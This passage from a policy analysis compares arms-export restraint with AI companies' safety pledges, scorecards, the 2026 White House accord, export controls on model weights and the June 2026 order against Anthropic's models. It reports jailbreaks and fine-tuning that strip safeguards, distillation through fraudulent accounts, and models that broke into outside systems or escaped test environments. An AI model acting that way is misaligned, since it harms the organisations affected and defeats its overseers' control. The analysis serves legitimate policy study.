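The business and trade scholars Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani counted changes of ownership instead, in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia* (2022). They identified 1,404 EU and G7 companies that owned 2,405 active subsidiaries in Russia when the invasion began. By late November 2022, about 120 of them, or 8.5 per cent, had divested at least one subsidiary. The Yale group strongly disputed the study.

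The ownership figure misses some restraint because a company can halt investment and stop shipping goods to Russia within days but need years to sell a factory there. The list of announcements overstates restraint because it includes companies that had promised only to pause new investment. From 2022, owners from countries Russia considered unfriendly also needed government permission to sell, and Russia later required them to sell for at least 50% below market value. Some of the companies that stayed may therefore have wanted to leave.

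It is hard to say how far principle motivated the exit. Sanctions made payments and supplies difficult, Western customers and employees demanded action, and the Russian market became less profitable and more dangerous. Companies that left for any of these reasons could call the decision ethical. The effect on Russia depended partly on what happened to the business afterwards. A Western owner that sold a working factory to a local buyer kept its promise to leave, but the factory could go on making much the same products.

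## AI companies' promises scored, and the case of model weights

Economists could test the chemical industry's code against the emissions that factories must report. Nobody publishes a comparable yearly figure for AI companies, so researchers studying whether they keep their promises have to rely mostly on the companies' own documents.

### From a promise to a score

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple the following July. They promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to help people recognise AI-made images and sound. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with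 a copy can run the model. The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them, and the White House created no procedure for checking them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded from the commitments themselves. Three indicators cover the promise about model weights: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the weights to staff who need it. The researchers searched each company's blog posts, technical papers and policies up to 31 December 2024. They gave a point only if the company's own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

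Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 of them, or 76 per cent. Two people scoring at random would agree on about half, so the scores depended a good deal on judgement. The whole team discussed the other 117 until it agreed.

The 16 companies averaged 52 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent, and Apple earned 4, or 13 per cent. The companies did worst on weight security, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies earned no points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and Amazon and Google each earned one. Anthropic was the only company to describe a programme against insider threats.

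All 30 indicators count equally. Seven concern public reporting and only three concern model weights, so a company could ignore weight security and still score 90 per cent.

### What the scores miss

A zero for weight security means Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of it. A company may have strong defences but not describe them, since a description could help thieves. Some of the 11 companies also had little to protect, because they mostly did not develop their own models. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

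Other scores are probably too generous. Nine companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound although they made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for a useful step even if the company's other conduct undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse.

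The scores also have no baseline, because nobody scored the companies before July 2023. All 16 earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which any company would want customers to know. The seven companies that signed first averaged about 70 per cent, against about 43 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better, which is the same selection problem that arises with arms codes and currency rules. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to show what they changed because of it.

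None of the 30 indicators records whether a company held back a model or turned away a customer. A high score is therefore evidence about procedures and disclosure, and only indirectly about what the company released.

The wording of the commitments also made some of them easy to keep. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, found a year after the signing that most companies technically met most of their commitments. Some companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, offered rewards for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The same article cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, into one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff planned the launch party before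 they knew whether the model was safe. If that is right, OpenAI did test the model as promised, but the tests were unlikely to delay the launch.

### Newer scorecards

The newest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is an American non-profit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, so it is not a neutral observer, but it leaves the grading to a panel of outside experts. The panel graded nine companies from 0 (an F) to 4 (an A) in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling extremely capable AI. The institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" by making companies' practices visible and comparable. Erickson thinks the same kind of pressure restrains arms exporters.

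The panel graded seven companies in both summer 2025 and summer 2026, and the table compares five of them. The 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the 2026 scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
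|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

The leading companies' scores rose slightly, while xAI's almost halved despite the publicity. Small changes may reflect different judgements by the panel. The grades also can't be compared with the 52 per cent average for the White House commitments, because the panel judges a company's overall practices, not whether it kept a particular promise.

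The panel has an advantage over Wang and colleagues because it can ask the companies. Fortune (2025) reports that five of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition answered a survey. Companies that answer can mention measures they have never published, which reduces the problem of silence, but the panel then has to rely on their own accounts.

Researchers have also graded developers' safety frameworks, which state the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Twelve companies published one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria, some of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism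 is that many commitments are too vague to tell whether the company has kept them. Officials had the same difficulty with the "clear risk" test in the EU's arms criteria.

### Promises that companies rewrote

Scorecards can also miss changes to the promises. A company that keeps six of its ten promises scores 60 per cent. If it deletes the four it broke, its score rises to 100 per cent although its conduct is the same.

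Google's pledge on weapons was the closest that a large AI company came to Leybold's charter, because it ruled out work that the law allowed. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Later that year it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required security certifications. The withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence than Leybold's refusal of the Israeli order, which Leybold could have filled. In 2022 Google accepted a share of the contract's successor.

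Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that supports national security, among other aims.

Other developers changed their safety frameworks:

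- In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly.
- In May 2025, shortly before it first applied its stricter level of security to a model, Anthropic narrowed that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Insider threats were the one part of weight security on which Anthropic alone had earned a point from Wang and colleagues.
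- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that a unilateral commitment made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found the same tendency at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which they said had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic's overall score nevertheless rose by 0.02. Improvements elsewhere may have offset this change, but a reader of the scores alone would not know that the promise had gone.

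Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited competition as their reason, which is the same undercutting problem that export controls face. OpenAI's clause resembles the EU procedure for arms sales, under which a government may approve a sale that another has refused if it explains why. But AI companies have no equivalent of the refusal notices, so a developer that holds back a model has no agreed way to ask its rivals to do the same.

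These changes are also some evidence that the old promises constrained companies. A company that expected no harm from breaking a promise would have little reason to withdraw it publicly and accept the criticism. But a promise offers limited protection if the company that made it can change it alone. The Nuclear Suppliers Group needed the consent of 45 governments to make an exception for India, whereas a company needs only the approval of its own managers and board to change its promise.

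### The White House Accord of 2026

In the summer of 2026 several developers had to admit that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic reported four cases of unauthorised access, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Like Responsible Care and the Leybold Charter, the accord followed a scandal.

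The accord commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

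The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on them with the White House in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

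Wang and colleagues wanted any successor to the 2023 commitments to be more precise, to suit the companies that signed it, and to let the public verify compliance. The accord does best on the choice of companies. It covers six that develop models, whereas in 2023 the White House asked firms that barely develop models to protect model weights. But Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 and are not among the six.

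The accord also improves on verification, which nobody was required to do in 2023. However, the auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish their findings, so outsiders could know that an audit took place without knowing its result. According to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", so a company with undemanding controls could pass. The outside audits of Responsible Care had the same weakness, and economists found no discernible effect on emissions or accidents after they began.

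In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which would hinder even a well-qualified auditor.

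The accord is least precise about the standards themselves. The December timetable sets a date by which standards must exist but lets each company write its own. None of the accord's four layers mentions protecting model weights from theft, the area in which the companies scored worst on their 2023 promises.

The accord also carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord continues the voluntary approach of 2023, as does an executive order from June 2026, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The signatories accept that Congress may eventually write the measures into law, but Congress is deadlocked over AI legislation, so the companies face little immediate threat of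 a law if they fall short. Short and Toffel's work on polluting factories suggests that self-regulation works best where inspectors are already watching closely.

### Weights as an export

Arms exporters worry that a buyer will pass the goods on. A model developer risks diversion before it has supplied anybody, because a thief who copies the weights obtains the whole product. The 2023 promise to protect weights addressed this risk, but it covered only unreleased weights and did not stop companies from publishing them.

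When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model becomes "open-weight": anyone can download the weights, run them on their own computers and adapt them. In export terms, the developer supplies every possible end user at once. Nobody signs an end-user certificate, and customs officers have no shipment to stop. When Britain revoked 62 licences for Libya in 2011, it could keep back whatever had not yet left the country. A developer that regrets a release can take down its own copy, but not the copies that other people have made.

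The developer also loses control of the safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards within minutes.

Gomes does not conclude that governments should restrict open weights. Closed models have the same weakness if the developer lets customers adapt them. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples for less than 20 cents. This is a fair point about how easily safeguards fail, but OpenAI can close a customer's account or withdraw the model afterwards, and the publisher of open weights cannot.

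Gomes also argues that restrictions move the danger elsewhere. He says most countries cannot train advanced models, so if they lose access to open weights they will turn to unmonitored copies or to suppliers under looser rules. Exporters make a similar argument when they say that somebody else will sell. Gomes's main evidence is chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Neither shows what happens when a developer withholds weights. The argument is stronger where a good substitute already exists, so it depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

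### The American rule on closed weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the first American export control on model weights. The rule added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to the control list (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to many destinations. The rule also capped how many AI chips most countries could import.

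A threshold of this kind is far more precise than "clear risk". A licensing officer can estimate the number of operations from the chips a developer used and how long they ran. But the number measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. If a model takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and better methods later cut the requirement to a fifth, a developer could train an equally capable model with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and its weights would need no licence.

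The rule did not cover open weights. A developer might have needed a licence to send a closed model to one foreign customer, but not to publish a similar model to the whole world. The government also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since foreigners could already download something better. In terms of the earlier inequality, it controlled weights only where a buyer had a low chance of getting an equivalent elsewhere.

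The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it, so nobody can say whether the control on weights would have changed what companies supplied. Several allies had objected to how the rule ranked them. The underlying export control law stayed in force, and the government used it in June 2026 to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models.

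### Encryption in the 1990s

Governments had already tried to control the export of something that people can copy for almost nothing. Until the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, and officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to stop American intelligence from reading their communications.

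In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal authorities investigated for three years whether he had exported a munition, then closed the case in 1996 without charging him. The rules restricted software but not books, so supporters printed PGP's source code as books, shipped them to Europe and had volunteers scan the pages back into a computer. Software companies also lobbied against the controls, and by 2000 the government had largely abandoned them.

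Woodward and Rogoyski count the export controls as a failure, and the controls did fail to keep strong encryption from foreigners. But they changed what American companies shipped. Firms such as Netscape sold the strong version of their software at home and sold foreigners a version with much shorter keys, which were easier to break. The law constrained the exporters it could punish, but foreign buyers found the same encryption methods elsewhere.

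A single uncontrolled copy is enough to defeat a control on model weights, as with encryption software, but weights are much harder to produce. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper, whereas training a leading model takes enormous computing power and a team of specialists. Only a few companies can do it, so a control on closed weights can fail in far fewer places, as long as none of those companies publishes a comparable model.

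### What anyone can download

Meta led the way in releasing open-weight models in the United States, but Woodward and Rogoyski say that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive, though running the model requires a lot of expensive hardware.

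British and American government testers measured how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks and compared it with leading closed American models, using the figures in this table.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, out of 41, that the model used to run code of its choice | 0 | about 20 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
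| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off some safeguards on the closed models to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the table implies. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. It clearly beat the previous best open model on the set of 41 flaws, scoring 32 per cent against 24 per cent, with partial credit for incomplete attacks.

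The gap in the table is roughly what a closed developer still withholds by keeping its weights secret. Withholding a model no better than Kimi K3 would deprive a foreign buyer of almost nothing, because the buyer could download Kimi K3. Withholding a stronger model matters only until someone publishes an equivalent. A promise to protect weights therefore delays foreign access, and the length of the delay depends on companies that never made the promise. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, signed neither the 2023 commitments nor the 2026 accord, much as China never joined the Wassenaar Arrangement.

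Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China has its own export controls and might restrict its companies' future releases, for example if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Such a restriction would affect only later models, because people abroad would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

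## Access to AI models over the internet

Most customers of closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic never receive a model's weights. They use a chatbot or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which sends each request to the developer's servers and returns the model's answer. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights stay in the United States while people abroad use the model's capabilities.

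### A supply that the seller can stop

An arms exporter decides whether to supply a customer before delivery, but a developer that sells API access makes that decision again with every request. The developer can refuse new customers, monitor what existing customers ask for, and cut any of them off immediately. Its customers depend on it as Israel's Soreq research centre depended on Leybold for spare parts, except that they need their supplier constantly.

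Developers have difficulty knowing who is using their models over the internet. A user in Shanghai can appear to be in Singapore by using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. Many people also use a model without having an account with its developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies build models into internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents, any of which may send requests on behalf of foreign staff. The developer may see a single account belonging to a firm in Ohio and not know which employee is behind each request.

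### Limits by country and by owner

OpenAI has never officially offered its products in mainland China or Hong Kong. In June 2024 it warned developers that it would start blocking API traffic from countries it did not support. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives the starting date as 9 July and names China, North Korea, Iran and Russia among those countries. American export controls did not then cover remote use of a model, so OpenAI was turning away Chinese business that those controls allowed.

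Until then, people in China had reached ChatGPT through VPNs and third-party apps, and developers had used proxy servers, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*. The new policy also affected some users OpenAI had not meant to target. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received the warning but could not work out which of several projects had caused it. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support staff said the traffic that triggered the warning came from China or Hong Kong, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the developer's total.

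The block probably did little to keep OpenAI's models out of China, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, kept selling them there through its Azure cloud service (OODA Loop's *Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models*). Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Zhipu also offered customers who switched free use of their own models. In the earlier inequality, the chance that somebody else would supply the buyer was close to one. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much traffic the block stopped.

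Restricting access by country does not block a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore began refusing to serve any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not supply, such as China. Like Leybold's charter, this policy rules out lawful sales, and an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

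The US government tried something similar in the same month, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates. The bureau suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

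### Copying a model through its answers

A barred user who gains access to a rival's hosted model may use it for distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training their own model on the replies. The new model can gain some of the original's abilities even though the original's weights never leave the rival's servers. For a hosted service, this is the closest equivalent to diversion.

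In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, too few to make any one account stand out. Only Anthropic holds the logs behind these figures, and the figures don't measure how much the three companies' models gained. If the count is roughly right, a seller of API access can detect and measure evasion, which arms exporters can rarely do. However, a published limit backed by account checks still let thousands of fraudulent accounts through.

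### Two versions of one model

Some developers have gone further and withheld their strongest models from nearly everyone. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and limited it to selected customers because it could outdo human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws (Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026)). No law required this restriction. The customers belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders a head start.

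This is better evidence of restraint than the scorecards, because the company kept a product that people wanted off general sale. But it does not prove the company was selfless. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that developers' warnings about their own models also serve as publicity in their competition to look like the leader.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two versions of a newer model, released on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the public version, used the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic could adjust the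 classifiers after release, whereas Netscape could not adjust its weaker foreign version after the sale.

Choosing which partners can use a model is much like deciding on export licences, but a company has to do it without a government's intelligence agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that American officials thought one Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm, was too closely linked to China.

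### Eighteen days in June

Three days after the June release, the government sent an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a stated transfer. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice that a new rule normally requires. The department has sent them fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a wider public rule (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026)).

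Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. Accounts of the next day differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before about a threat to national security.

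The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. The company would need a licence before it supplied either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026)). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so the order covered foreigners living in America without permanent residency, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

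Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans, who needed no licence. Reddie suggests the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it did make the order hard to ignore.

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to exempt a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only. Semafor puts the list at more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

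The table sets the company's own limits beside the order.

| User | What Anthropic allowed on 9 June | What the order required | When access returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| American member of the public | Fable 5 | Nothing | 1 July |
| Member of the public in an allied country | Fable 5 | A licence | 1 July |
| Anybody in China | Nothing | A licence | Anthropic still barred them |
| American organisation chosen as a partner | Mythos 5 | A licence for its foreign staff | 26 June, if on the government's list |
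| Foreign organisation chosen as a partner | Mythos 5 | A licence | Later than 30 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | A licence | Mythos 5 from 26 June |

Lutnick said he was worried about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic already refused to serve people in China, so the order could hinder Chinese spies only if they had got in under false names. The shutdown cut off any such spies, but most of the access it ended was access that Anthropic had chosen to provide and that the government had not objected to before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

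### Whether the danger was real

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter was based on the risk that foreign military intelligence users would obtain the models. Sacks called the jailbreak grave and said it made a cyber weapon usable. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used it. That report relied on unnamed sources and did not explain the evidence, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it. An administration official told Axios that rival models did not raise the same concern because none exceeded Mythos's level.

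Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said such evaluations were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not formally review the letter, and Kessler said they did not have to (S&P Global (2026)).

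Anthropic replied on the evening of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique had found only a few minor flaws that were already known. It later tested eight other models on the one case in which Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw. All of them could do the same, including Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

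These tests are strong evidence that the reported incident gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about future incidents. Only the safeguards separated the public version from Mythos 5, and outsiders had bypassed part of them within days of the launch. Anthropic answers that nobody had found a method that unlocked hacking in general, despite thousands of hours of testing, but concedes that somebody probably will for any developer's model. The two sides therefore disagreed about the facts and about whether a narrow jailbreak is enough reason to withdraw a model, a standard that would prevent any developer from releasing one.

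The motive for the order is harder to judge. Anthropic had been in conflict with the Pentagon for months after refusing terms that it feared would allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order.

Anthropic settled the dispute by changing its product. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity (Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*). In September, Lutnick said, "They've done what we asked" (Axios' *Lutnick*, 2026).

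### Whether using a model is an export

The main legal objection is that Anthropic had exported nothing. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives neither the technology nor the source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

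American law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, this counts as an export to the engineer's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a chatbot's user receives controlled technology, since the user sees neither the weights nor the code. The government might reply that users can extract the technology from the answers through distillation. But the same rules exempt compiled software, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work.

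Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He considers its legal framework plausible and suggests that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyber weapon. That would justify controls on some answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the fact in dispute.

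Other objections concern the letter's scope and the procedure behind it. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users in named countries, yet he applied the licence requirement worldwide. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology, and four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that accompanies it (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

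Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The government had withdrawn the order before a judge ruled on it, so no court has tested its claim to control remote access.

### Allies without an alternative

Foreign governments lost access along with everyone else. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5.

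The EU had launched a plan to reduce its dependence on foreign technology earlier in June, before the order. Cameron Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary during the Snowden leaks of 2013, had already heard diplomats complain that Project Glasswing was at first open only to Americans. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Kerry compares the order's effect on trust with that of the leaks, which sent European customers looking for non-American suppliers. In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), Christakis disagrees with those who saw the order as a weapon aimed at Europe and thinks it may have answered a legitimate security concern, even if it was disproportionate.

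It is uncertain whether buyers will leave. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that open Chinese models would make an attractive back-up for some purposes, but that no other country was close to the United States in chips and data centres (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)). Five US senators wrote that a Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the shutdown, which is at most evidence of what investors expected. William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that earlier strict American controls on night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to turn to other suppliers, and other countries to develop their own.

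### No standing rule

This is-informed letter has not led to a public rule, as such letters often do. The senators complained on 3 August that developers and customers still had no public standard for when the government would restrict a model (Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). An executive order of 2 June lets developers show a model to the government up to 30 days before release, and explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take that route. That knowledge changes how the voluntary scheme works.

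On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. It said that officials had asked for this and called it a short-term step. Anthropic's staged release in April had been its own decision, but by late June it was hard to tell how much of a company's caution came from wanting to avoid a letter.

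The White House accord of September covers companies' internal controls and audits, not who may use a model. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November, but it concerns rented computing power (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

### Set against the arms record

The order was as precise as an embargo, naming two products and making clear who counted as foreign, and Anthropic complied in full within hours. That fits the finding that governments obey named bans far better than vague criteria, although the threat of prosecution would probably have been enough to secure compliance by itself. The conditions for lifting the order were as vague as the EU's "clear risk" criterion. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, without saying what would have been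 inadequate. Companies' own limits are also precise, since a country or a 50 per cent shareholding is easy to define, but they fail when the seller cannot establish a customer's country or owner.

Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, so it knows far more about what its customers do than a rifle manufacturer could. Outsiders, however, know less about access to AI models than about arms sales, because no customs office records API traffic and no developer has to report whom it refused. If a company quietly served a firm it had promised to bar, journalists would have no trade figures that could reveal the sale, so the fear of scandal that Erickson describes would be weaker. The June order became public at once because it affected everybody. If Lutnick had restricted only ten foreign customers, the letter might have stayed secret.

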